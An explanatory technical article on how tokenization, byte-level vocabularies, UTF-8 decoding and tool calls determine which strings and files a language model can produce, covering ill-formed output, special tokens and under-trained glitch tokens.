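# How tool access enlarges the set of outputs a language model can produce

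## What does it mean for a language model to be able to produce an output?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*. Each token stands for a short string, such as a word, part of a word or a few bytes, and belongs to a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. A chatbot's reply is a sequence of tokens, and ordinary software joins their strings into the text on the screen. Many models now also have tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs a program, searches the web or edits a file, and sends back the result.

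A language model system may be unable to produce a given file, number or message because its vocabulary has no way to spell it, because the model gives it a probability so small that nobody will ever see it, or because the software between the model and the reader alters it. Tools bypass some of these limits but not others. To tell which, we need to know how tokens become text and what we mean by saying a model "can" produce an output.

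### From scores to displayed text

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, prints token by token the reply of the company's model GPT-4o to a request for the blue heart emoji and its name. The fourteen-token reply was "Here is the blue heart emoji and its name:", followed by the emoji and the words "Blue Heart".

Before each token, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every item $i$ in the vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever the reply already contains. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

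$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Sampling software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text so far, and the model computes new scores. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the sequence (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025, *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*). In the tutorial's reply, "Here" had a probability of 94.72% and " is", with its leading space, 99.56%. The least likely token drawn was the colon with its two line breaks, at 89.3%. Multiplying the fourteen probabilities gives a 72.19% chance of drawing these tokens in this order.

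At this point the model has produced a list of tokens, but a reader needs characters. The tokens are converted first to bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, and then to characters. Computers usually write characters as bytes using UTF-8, an internet standard defined in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, and all other characters take two, three or four. The token " blue" therefore stands for five bytes: 32 for the space, then 98, 108, 117 and 101 for the letters.

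The blue heart emoji takes up four bytes, which GPT-4o split into two tokens, one for 240, 159 and 146 and one for 153. In binary, 240 is 11110000, and the four leading ones mark the start of a four-byte character. Each of the other three bytes begins with 10. Without these markers, the remaining bits form the number 128,153, the emoji's number in Unicode, the worldwide catalogue of characters.

Neither of those two tokens is a character by itself. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two steps that programmers often combine. *Detokenization* joins the strings of the chosen tokens into one byte sequence, and decoding then reads that sequence as UTF-8. Software that joins the tokens before decoding shows a heart. Software that decodes each token as it arrives, as a chat window might do to show text early, encounters three bytes that are not valid UTF-8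 by themselves and replaces them with the *replacement character* U+FFFD, often drawn as a question mark in a diamond. The paper proves that the two procedures can give different results and traces the resulting bug through several widely used programs for serving models. The *text channel* is the whole path from the chosen tokens, through detokenization and decoding, to what a reader or program receives.

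### One text, many token sequences

Several token sequences can decode to the same text, though each sequence decodes to only one text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) give examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. The word "the" is token 1169, but token 83 ("t") followed by token 258 ("he") also decodes to "the", as does 400 ("th") followed by 68 ("e"). The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it, always turns "the" into 1169, which is called the *canonical tokenization* of the text. The result never varies because, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, the most common method, byte-pair encoding, splits the text into bytes and then applies a learned list of merges in a fixed order.

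Training data normally contains only canonical token sequences, but models also generate non-canonical ones. Chatzi and colleagues repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to translate the same sentence into German. Two of the replies had identical text, but one used 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model had built "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" from different tokens. A customer who pays by the token would have paid 7.7% more for the longer version.

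The probability that a model writes a given string $s$ is therefore a sum over every token sequence $t$ that decodes to it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t\,:\,\mathrm{decode}(t)=s} P(t)$$

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 token sequences that spell "Hello, world" in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the canonical one has nearly all the probability. For a phrase that short, the canonical sequence alone gives a good estimate of the phrase's total probability. The estimate gets worse for longer texts. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, they found that the most likely tokenization was often not the canonical one.

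A language model computes on tokens rather than text, so two token sequences that spell the same string can have very different probabilities. After the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one", which includes the space, a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends in a separate token for the space, the token "one" gets a probability of 0.0000005, although the resulting text is the same. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that tokenization also matters on the input side. When they randomly split test questions in 27 languages into non-canonical tokens, without changing the wording, the average scores of three open models fell by about 10%, 11% and 24%.

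### The tool-call loop

A language model makes a tool call by generating tokens, just as it generates any other text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses the 50th Fibonacci number as an example. The model writes a few lines of Python between markers that separate code from prose. Surrounding software recognises the markers, runs the program and inserts the result, 12586269025, into the context as further tokens. The model then continues and may write another call. The loop ends when the model writes a response without a call. A tool that runs programs like this is called a *code interpreter*. The software inserts the result without sampling it from the model, so those tokens enter the context however low a probability the model would have assigned them.

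### Five senses of "can produce"

SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any file into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The hash of a one-megabyte photograph taken this morning appears on no web page and in no training set. Can a language model produce those 64 digits? The question has at least five reasonable readings with different answers, so each later section states which reading it uses.

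An output is *expressible* if at least one token sequence decodes to it. The hash is expressible because a vocabulary that contains all sixteen hexadecimal digits can spell every possible hash. Expressibility depends only on the vocabulary and the decoding software, so the hash would be expressible even for a model with random weights. Whether any byte sequence is inexpressible depends on the kind of vocabulary.

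A probability above zero asks for a little more. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, define the *support* of a model with distribution $p$, for a prompt $x$, as the set of outputs $y$ that it gives any probability at all:

$$\mathrm{supp}(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

Their $y$ is a whole sequence of generated steps. A text belongs to the support if any of its token sequences does. This condition is easy to meet because softmax gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite output that the generation rules permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. OpenAI's printout lists " heart" at 100.0%, but that figure is rounded, and every other token still has a small positive probability. Under plain sampling, the support therefore includes the correct hash and every incorrect one.

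Deployed systems often discard improbable tokens before each draw. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) describes the usual rules. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. The probability of a sequence is a product with one factor per token, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) uses the same form for truncated sampling. A sequence that contains even one discarded token therefore has probability zero. Suppose a model writes one hexadecimal digit per token and the sampler keeps the ten most likely digits at each step. Then only $10^{64}$ of the $16^{64}$ possible hashes remain in the support, fewer than one in ten trillion. The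 photograph's hash is almost certainly not among them, though it is still expressible.

Since "above zero" says so little, researchers often set a threshold $\varepsilon$. Lin and Xu call the outputs that reach it the *empirical support*:

$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

This definition comes from an earlier version of *The Invisible Leash?*. The current version uses the same name for the set of questions on which a model gets at least one verified success in a fixed number of tries. The earlier definition, based on outputs, is the one to use when asking about particular strings.

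The formula does not fix $\varepsilon$, but the number of tries suggests a scale. If one try succeeds with probability $s$, then $n$ independent tries succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so an output with probability far below $1/n$ will rarely appear. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change whether a model counts as able to produce an output. In tests by Wu and colleagues on a hard graph-colouring task, a base model answered 12% of the questions correctly with one attempt per question and all of them with 2,048 attempts per question.

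Repeated attempts don't help with the photograph's hash. A model that can only guess produces 256 given bits with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, so even a trillion trillion attempts would have about a $10^{-53}$ chance of producing the hash at least once. The hash is therefore outside the empirical support for any threshold that anyone could test.

That calculation depends on the assumption that the model can only guess. Lin and Xu ensure this by assuming a random oracle, an idealised black box whose answers nobody can work out without querying it. SHA-256, however, is a published algorithm, so a model could in principle write out the steps and reach the right digits without guessing, but the calculation would be very long. The algorithm splits a file into 64-byte blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds of additions and bit operations. One megabyte makes about 16,000 blocks,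 and so about a million rounds. Writing out the full calculation would take many millions of tokens, and the model would have to do it without a mistake.

An output is *achievable within a token budget* if the model can produce it using a limited number of tokens. Writing out the hash calculation might fit within the budget for a five-letter word, which fills a single block, but not for the photograph. Lin and Xu use *feasible support* to mean the solution strategies that a model can carry out within a fixed number of tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own writing and all traffic with tools. A program that hashes a file on disk takes a few dozen tokens to write, whatever the size of the file.

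The most demanding reading is that the model produces the output *reliably on request*. Lambert distinguishes pass@k, which requires at least one success in k tries, from pass^k, which requires success on every try. If a system is right 90% of the time and its tries are independent, it will almost surely be right at least once in ten tries, but it has only a 35% chance of being right all ten times. An output can therefore be well within the empirical support and still be useless to a program that needs it on every run.

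Reliability also depends on the prompt. If the request contains the 64 digits and asks for a copy, the string that had a probability of $10^{-77}$ becomes a likely reply, though not a certain one. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tests this reliability directly, with 50 trials for each type and length of string, from 30 to 3,000 characters, and counts only exact matches. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 97.38% of code passages exactly but only 56.03% of passages from contracts. The contract passages were still possible to copy, since Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, went from 19.15% to 98.58% on them after fine-tuning with the paper's copying method. A code interpreter turns producing the photograph's hash into a copying task. The model writes one line of code, the tool puts the 64 digits into the context, and the model then has to copy them without a mistake.

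## Which byte sequences can a model's tokens spell?

The 64 digits of a photograph's hash are plain characters, but the photograph itself is a string of arbitrary bytes, many of which don't belong to any character. A model can write the file directly only if some sequence of its tokens combines to form exactly those bytes. Whether such a sequence exists is a question of expressibility, which depends on the vocabulary the model's designers chose and not on the probabilities the model assigns.

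### Vocabularies of characters only

UTF-8 can encode 1,112,064 characters. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, many of which are whole words. A vocabulary of this size that contains only characters and strings of characters therefore has to leave many characters out. According to *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, the workshop version of Firestone and colleagues' paper, such a vocabulary needs thousands of basic entries to cover typical input acceptably and more than a million to cover every character.

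T5, which Google released in 2019 and researchers still fine-tune, has such gaps. Its vocabulary lacks the curly braces { and }, as *Doc2Dict* (2021) reports, so no sequence of its original tokens decodes to an object in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. *FOL2NS* (2026), which translates logical formulas into English, found no logical operators or quantifiers in the vocabulary either. *GIRT-Model* (2024), which generates templates for bug reports, found that T5's tokenizer deletes line breaks before it splits the text and that it turned the markers of a hidden comment into a token that means "unknown". In *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2023), about half of 100 sampled errors in database queries came from characters such as ^, and the paper adds that no full list of the characters T5 handles badly is available.

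A missing character has a probability of exactly zero under every prompt, and further training cannot change that while the vocabulary stays the same. Adding a token helps only if the model then learns to use it. *Doc2Dict* assigned the braces to spare entries in T5's vocabulary, and after fine-tuning the model handled JSON about as accurately as YAML or XML. Only 0.26% of its outputs across all formats failed a format check. *FOL2NS* tried to add the logical symbols similarly, but the model did not recognise them without more training, so *FOL2NS* replaced each symbol with an ordinary word.

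Some information is lost before the tokenizer applies its vocabulary. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, compares tokenizers on 540 files of code in 18 programming languages. Standard text clean-up removes indentation, which is part of the syntax in some of these languages, so two different programs can become the same token sequence. The tokenizer of BERTurk, another Turkish model, had a lossless round-trip rate of 0% on these files, compared with 100% for MoganBert-TR's own tokenizer, which preserves indentation.

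### Adding the 256 bytes

A vocabulary with one token for each of the 256 possible bytes has no gaps at all. The proof takes two lines. Let $b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n$ be any finite byte sequence, and let $t_i$ be the token that stands for the single byte $b_i$. Detokenization joins the tokens' strings in order, so

$$\mathrm{detok}(t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n) = \mathrm{detok}(t_1)\,\mathrm{detok}(t_2)\cdots\mathrm{detok}(t_n) = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n .$$

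The argument assumes only that detokenizing a sequence of tokens gives the same bytes as detokenizing each token separately and joining the results. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa et al., 2025) includes this property in its definition of a tokenizer. All 256 single-byte tokens are also necessary, because a model can spell a one-byte file only if some token stands for exactly that byte.

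The proof does not cover how long a token sequence must be or how likely a model is to produce it. At one byte per token, a one-megabyte photograph would take about a million tokens, and a trained model would have to generate every one correctly.

Some vocabularies deliberately leave out the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses. Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, so that 89 means 8 × 16 + 9, or 137. In this notation, the 13 bytes are C0, C1 and F5 to FF. The Unicode Standard disallows C0 and C1 because they could only begin a needlessly long encoding of a character that fits into one byte. It disallows the bytes from F5 up because they would either begin the encoding of a number above Unicode's maximum or match none of the permitted patterns. Land and Bartolo found vocabularies with exactly the remaining 243 bytes, while the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families include all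 256.

A model with 243 byte tokens can spell every valid text but not every file. JPEG images, for example, begin with FF, one of the 13 missing bytes. Compressed files look almost random, and a random sequence of 1,000 bytes avoids all 13 with a probability of $(243/256)^{1000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. StarCoder2, a family of models for code, also lacks a token for F1, the first byte in the encoding of 262,144 numbers that Unicode has not yet assigned to characters. When F1 occurs in an input, StarCoder2's tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-text token.

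### Byte-fallback and byte-level vocabularies

One of the two ways designers combine bytes with longer tokens is a *byte-fallback* vocabulary. Every token in it is a valid string of characters except for the single-byte tokens, which the tokenizer uses only when nothing else fits. Firestone and colleagues give the example of ꙮ, a letter that occurs in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 3 has no token for it and spells it with the three byte tokens EA, 99 and AE. Tokenizers can also use the fallback for very common characters. In the forum post *What are the &lt;0x00&gt; to &lt;0xFF&gt; in the tokenizer.json*, jiang719 wondered why a tokenizer had turned both line breaks in a short C function into the byte token for 0A.

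The longer tokens in a *byte-level* vocabulary have no such condition, because the tokenizer learns its merges on bytes and ignores where characters begin and end. For example, the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 includes the token E0 A5 8D E0 A4, which a byte-fallback vocabulary could not contain. It consists of one complete character and the first two bytes of another, both from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Sanskrit.

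Firestone and colleagues sorted the main model families up to November 2025 by type. The table adds T5 for comparison.

| Vocabulary | Every character expressible? | Every byte sequence expressible? | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | No | No | T5 |
| Byte-fallback | Yes, with the 243 bytes of UTF-8 | Only with all 256 bytes | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Mixtral, Gemma 1 to 3, Phi-3 |
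| Byte-level | Yes, with the 243 bytes of UTF-8 | Only with all 256 bytes | OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen up to Qwen3, Llama 3, OLMo 1 and 2, Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4, Command R, Stable LM 1 and 2, CodeGen 1 and 2 |

Llama's tokenizer changed type in the third generation, when Meta switched from a software library that requires valid characters to a vocabulary derived from OpenAI's. Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that compares the two types in otherwise identical models, probably because training a large model twice costs too much.

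Newer open models follow the same pattern. *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen-3.5 and Gemma 3 as using GPT-2-style vocabularies, which are byte-level. Firestone and colleagues instead classify Gemma 3 as byte-fallback and show its three byte tokens for ꙮ as an example. Both types contain byte tokens, so it makes no difference to the question of ill-formed output which type a model uses. Closed models are harder to check. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that Anthropic had published tokenizer code for Claude 2 with a warning that it was not accurate for Claude 3.

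### Ill-formed output

Byte tokens fill gaps in the vocabulary, but they also let a model produce output that is not text. Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is ill-formed UTF-8, a model using it can generate ill-formed output. The simplest example is that token alone. Every byte token from 0x80 upward is ill-formed by itself, so the theorem covers both byte-fallback and byte-level vocabularies.

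A vocabulary can cover every character and rule out ill-formed output only if it has a separate token for each character. Suppose a character has no token of its own but some sequence of tokens spells it. The first token in the sequence then holds only the beginning of the character's bytes, which is ill-formed on its own. A vocabulary with fewer than a million tokens therefore either cannot spell some characters or can spell ill-formed output.

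The theorem shows only that such output is possible. To find out how well models learn to avoid it, Moon and colleagues trained a model with 355 million parameters and a small byte-fallback vocabulary on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and tested it at 420 points during training. In the main test, they gave the model the first two bytes of a character missing from its vocabulary, with no other context, and had it continue. Its scores for valid UTF-8, which gave partial credit for an unfinished character, levelled off after 4.2 billion tokens, while perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion.

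At the end of training, the model scored between 95% and 96% on characters from its training data and 86.97% on characters it had never seen. The unseen characters had four bytes and the others three, so Moon and colleagues ran a further test to separate the effect of novelty from that of length. Given only the first byte of an unseen character, the model scored 48.2% on three-byte characters and zero on four-byte ones. For the four-byte characters, it wrote F0 9F 92 95 in all 43 samples. This is the two-hearts emoji, the only four-byte character in its training data. The score was presumably zero because the model wrote a complete emoji after the given first byte instead of finishing the character that byte began.

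Moon and colleagues also tested ten open models with a strict score that gives no partial credit. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 scored 89.8%, Mistral 7B 49.9% and the smallest Gemma 3 0.9%. These scores are a poor guide to how often users see broken characters, because the prompts contained fragments of rare characters and the strict score, taken after a fixed number of steps, counts an output as invalid even if it just stopped halfway through a character. Context also helped the trained model learn valid encoding sooner.

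Valid bytes can still spell the wrong character. When Moon and colleagues gave their own model a sentence and the first bytes of the next character, it completed the intended character in 60.30% of cases. In their comparison across models, Llama 2 completed 33.1% of characters correctly, while the larger Qwen-3.5 completed only 0.5% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 completed none. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with small byte-fallback vocabularies get more training in writing bytes, because more characters lack tokens of their own. If Firestone and colleagues are right that Gemma 3 is a byte-fallback model, the size of the vocabulary probably matters more than its type. Software can guarantee valid UTF-8 by blocking tokens that would break the encoding as the model writes, but this does not guarantee the right character.

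### From bytes to text

A model with all 256 byte tokens can spell any file, but most users receive only the decoded text. Firestone and colleagues list three ways for decoding software to handle ill-formed byte sequences: stop with an error, drop the offending bytes or replace them. Stopping can crash the whole program. An early version of SynCode, a tool that makes a model's output follow a grammar, crashed on all 100 examples in an emoji test until its developers rewrote it to work on bytes.

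Silently dropping ill-formed bytes is riskier. The Unicode Standard strongly discourages it because the text before and after the gap can join to form something with a new meaning. If a stray byte separates "del" from "ete", dropping it produces "delete". Firestone and colleagues think the warning applies especially to software that runs code written by a language model. Deployed tokenizers usually replace ill-formed bytes with U+FFFD, the replacement character.

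The first eight bytes of every PNG image show the effect of replacement. They identify the file type, and in hexadecimal they are

$$\texttt{89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A}$$

Suppose a model writes these eight bytes with eight byte tokens. Detokenization returns them unchanged. The decoder then reads the first byte, 89, which is 10001001 in binary. A byte that begins with 10 can only continue a character, but no character has started, so the decoder replaces it with U+FFFD. The next three bytes are the letters P, N and G, and the last four are control characters for line breaks and the end of a file. The decoder keeps all seven because each is a valid one-byte character.

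The result is a text of eight characters. When a program saves it as UTF-8, the replacement character takes three bytes, EF BF BD, so the file begins with ten bytes instead of eight:

$$\texttt{EF BF BD 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A}$$

An image viewer that checks the signature will reject the file. No one can repair the file from the text alone, because all 128 byte values from 80 to FF become the same replacement character when a P follows. Someone who knows the PNG format could put 89 back, but the compressed image data contains many damaged bytes that no format rule can restore.

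The length of the damaged file can also depend on the software. For the bytes F0 80 80 41, the Unicode Consortium allows a decoder to return either one or three replacement characters (U+FFFD) before the letter A. Many programs now follow a common rule that replaces the truncated beginning of a valid character with a single U+FFFD and almost every other bad byte with a separate U+FFFD.

For arbitrary files, the text channel is therefore often a tighter limit than the vocabulary. A vocabulary with 256 byte tokens can spell any byte sequence, but only well-formed UTF-8 reaches the reader intact. Of the 65,536 possible two-byte sequences, 16,384 consist of two one-byte characters and 1,920 of one two-byte character, so 28% are well-formed. The share falls to about 0.9% for eight bytes and to about $10^{-25}$ for a hundred.

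The loss occurs in the software around the model, so different software can avoid it. A programmer who runs an open model can save the detokenized bytes before they are decoded as text and get a correct PNG signature. Someone who uses a chat window can't do this and has to get the file in another form, such as a program that writes it.

### Why decoding in pieces gives a different text

Even valid text can suffer in the text channel if software decodes it too early, as with the blue heart emoji. In symbols, Firestone and colleagues' result is that for some byte sequences $x$ and $y$,

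$$\mathrm{decode}(x)\,\mathrm{decode}(y) \neq \mathrm{decode}(xy),$$

because the boundary between $x$ and $y$ falls inside a character. They illustrate this with the opening of the Rigveda, a collection of Sanskrit hymns, which begins *agnim īḷe*, "I praise Agni". In GPT-4's vocabulary these words take twelve tokens. The fifth is the one that ends with the first two bytes of another character, here the letter *n*, and the sixth contains only the letter's last byte, A8. If a program decodes the first five tokens and the other seven separately, neither half contains a complete *n*. The letter disappears, although the model has written every byte correctly.

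Two words from a Serbian poem stay intact in Qwen3's vocabulary because no token happens to split one of their Cyrillic letters. A programmer who tests only English, or only this Serbian example, would miss the bug.

Programs that display text as it arrives usually handle a split character by keeping the raw tokens, decoding them again after each new one, and holding back the text while it still ends in a replacement character. This works as long as the program has all the tokens from the beginning. It can't repair two halves that were decoded separately, because decoding has already discarded the split character's bytes.

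### Special tokens and their names

The two-line proof covers strings of bytes, but a special token can have effects that its written name does not. Land and Bartolo describe special tokens as manually defined entries that usually bypass the tokenizer's normal splitting and often serve as control signals, such as marking the beginning of an input. Each has a name, typically in angle or square brackets. A model can write the name of its end-of-text token in ordinary characters, including the brackets, and continue its reply. If the sampler draws the token itself, the reply ends, and the reader normally doesn't see the token because the decoding software omits it.

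The text that reaches a reader can therefore contain a special token's name but not the token itself. Software that recognises tool calls by the special token's number will ignore the same name spelled in ordinary characters, but software that searches the decoded text for the name will match both.

Confusion also arises on the input side. Some models learn by filling in words that a mask token hides, and web pages about such models often spell out the token's name. *MoganBert-TR* needed careful tokenizer settings, because the wrong ones would have turned every such mention into a real mask in the training data. Land and Bartolo suspect this has happened to other models. They found mask tokens that should have been untrained but seemed to have occurred in training, probably because code and guides mention them by name.

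A special token can also be common in a model's input and almost absent from its output. AI21's Jamba model was clearly trained on text containing its start-of-text token, but Land and Bartolo could not get it to give that token a probability above about $10^{-8}$. Deployed models do sometimes output control tokens. When Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's large model to repeat strings, it occasionally responded with control tokens, including the one that announces a tool call.

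### Models without tokenizers

Some models read and write single bytes instead of longer tokens from a learned vocabulary. *Bolmo* (2025) is a family of such models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, converted from existing token-based models. They perform as well as or better than comparable token-based models and are nearly as fast. Speed was long the main argument against working with bytes, because a model that writes one byte per step needs many more steps for the same text.

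A model like this can write every character, and each text has exactly one spelling, so the sum over token sequences from the previous section has only one term. But any model whose vocabulary contains all 256 bytes can spell the same texts. Chijiwa and colleagues show how to convert a token-based model into one that predicts single bytes and generates the same texts with the same probabilities. The probabilities match exactly only if the original model never writes non-canonical token sequences. Real models sometimes do, but the conversion was almost lossless in tests with several of them.

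Removing the tokenizer does not let any more byte sequences through the text channel. Each byte from 80 to FF is still ill-formed by itself, so the theorem about ill-formed output still applies. If a byte-based model writes the PNG signature into a chat window, the decoder replaces the 89 and the saved text has ten bytes, as before.

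## Which expressible strings do trained models fail to write?

Trained models fail to write some strings that can be spelled with their vocabularies, including short ones in ordinary letters. The models either assign these strings too little probability for them to appear in practice or don't write them reliably when asked.

### Under-trained tokens

A model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, the token's *input embedding*. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, clustered the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by embedding and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT about these strings, it repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

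They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, always taking the most likely next token. It failed to repeat a few thousand, and further tests with ChatGPT narrowed these to 374. About 241 of these were word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so led to stalling, unrelated words or insults, such as the GPT-3 model's output of "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

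Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from scraped web text, while the model was trained on a more carefully selected collection. Usernames and strings from online shops and game logs were common enough in the scraped text to get their own tokens, but rare or absent in the training data. A token that appears rarely or never in the training data is called *under-trained*.

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights. The model computes each token's score from an internal state $h$, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and an output vector $w_i$ for the token:

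$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

Whenever some other token is the correct next one, training lowers the score of an unused token. This pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens that they know to be unused into a reference vector $u$, and measure how far each token's vector points away from it:

$$1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

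A small value makes a token suspect. If a model has separate input embeddings, their length is a second clue. Many developers use weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, and nothing counteracts the shrinking of a token's input embedding if the token never occurs in the training data.

Such clues can mislead. A commenter on the article *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* objected that an embedding's length reflects many factors. Land and Bartolo guard against this by testing the most suspect 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a normal token very likely. They confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% for every prompt. When they tested almost the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo v1.7, they confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone, so testing only the top 2% misses few.

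The confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The counts also support Rumbelow and Watkins's explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178.

Trained models commonly fail to write certain single bytes. UTF-8 text never contains some bytes, such as the FF at the start of a JPEG image, so a model trained on such text has no examples of them to learn from, even if its vocabulary has tokens for them. In GPT-2, the tokens for all control characters except the line feed also appear untrained. Two of these characters, 0D and 1A, occur in the signature of every PNG file.

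Other tokens get no training because the tokenizer never produces them. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) detect these tokens by tokenizing each token's string and checking whether the same single token comes back. For example, if a tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding the tokens "infor" and "mation" won't make its merge rules produce them from that word. When developers extend a vocabulary in the usual way, by adding tokens from a separately trained tokenizer, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the new tokens are unreachable through merges. Continuing the original tokenizer's training on new text adds no unreachable tokens.

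### Under-trained tokens in newer models

Models released after GPT-3 have the same problem. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes how these two models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested whether ten open models could repeat, spell out, and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one test on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens, and failed the repetition test on 7% to 10%.

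These percentages are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but they don't show that models have got worse. Tang and colleagues counted any reply that was not an exact match as a failure, even if the right token was a close second. Land and Bartolo counted a failure only when the model gave the right token a probability below 1%, and they left out tokens that contain partial characters. The evidence for the closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as showing that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but that post is about strange replies to the ordinary phrase "see the below".

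*GlitchPatch* shows that many of these failures can be repaired without changing the model. In one example, a model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but correctly described a library of icons when the prompt contained "fort awesome", with a space. Tang and colleagues' software replaces the faulty token in the input with other tokens that spell exactly the same string, which fixed 82% of the repetition failures on average. The models could therefore already write most of these strings, and failed because they could not read the token in the request.

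A string is out of reach only if every way of spelling it in tokens is improbable, and an under-trained token blocks only one of those spellings. A single byte, however, has no other spelling. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens were bytes or other short units for which Tang and colleagues had no substitute.

### Improbable pairs of incomplete tokens

Models can also fail on well-trained tokens in an unfamiliar combination. Byte-level vocabularies contain *incomplete tokens*, which begin or end partway through a character. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, paired such tokens so that the end of one and the start of the next form a valid character. In "サーミ能", for example, the first token ends with two of the three bytes of ミ and the second begins with the last one. The string mixes two scripts in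 a way that training text is unlikely to contain.

To exclude under-trained tokens, Jang and colleagues used only the better-trained half of each vocabulary. They asked the model to repeat each string in four prompts and counted a failure only if it got the string wrong in all four. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with a similar amount of training, then retested the original strings split at character boundaries.

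| Model | Failures, improbable pairs | Failures, ordinary pairs | Failures, same strings split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The different split reduced failures in four of the five models, even though the tokenizer would never produce it and the model had more tokens to recall. As with the *GlitchPatch* repairs, the text itself was mostly not the obstacle. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command R was an exception.

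### Tokens that can never score highest

Some tokens cannot win under any prompt because of where their output vectors lie. Suppose the vector of token $t$ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with weights $a_i \ge 0$ that add up to one. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores:

$$w_t = \sum_{i \neq t} a_i w_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_t = \sum_{i \neq t} a_i z_i \le \max_{i \neq t} z_i$$

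The vector $w_t$ lies in the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, so token $t$'s score is a weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other token always scores as high or higher. If $w_t$ lies strictly inside the hull, some other token always scores higher, unless all the scores are equal.

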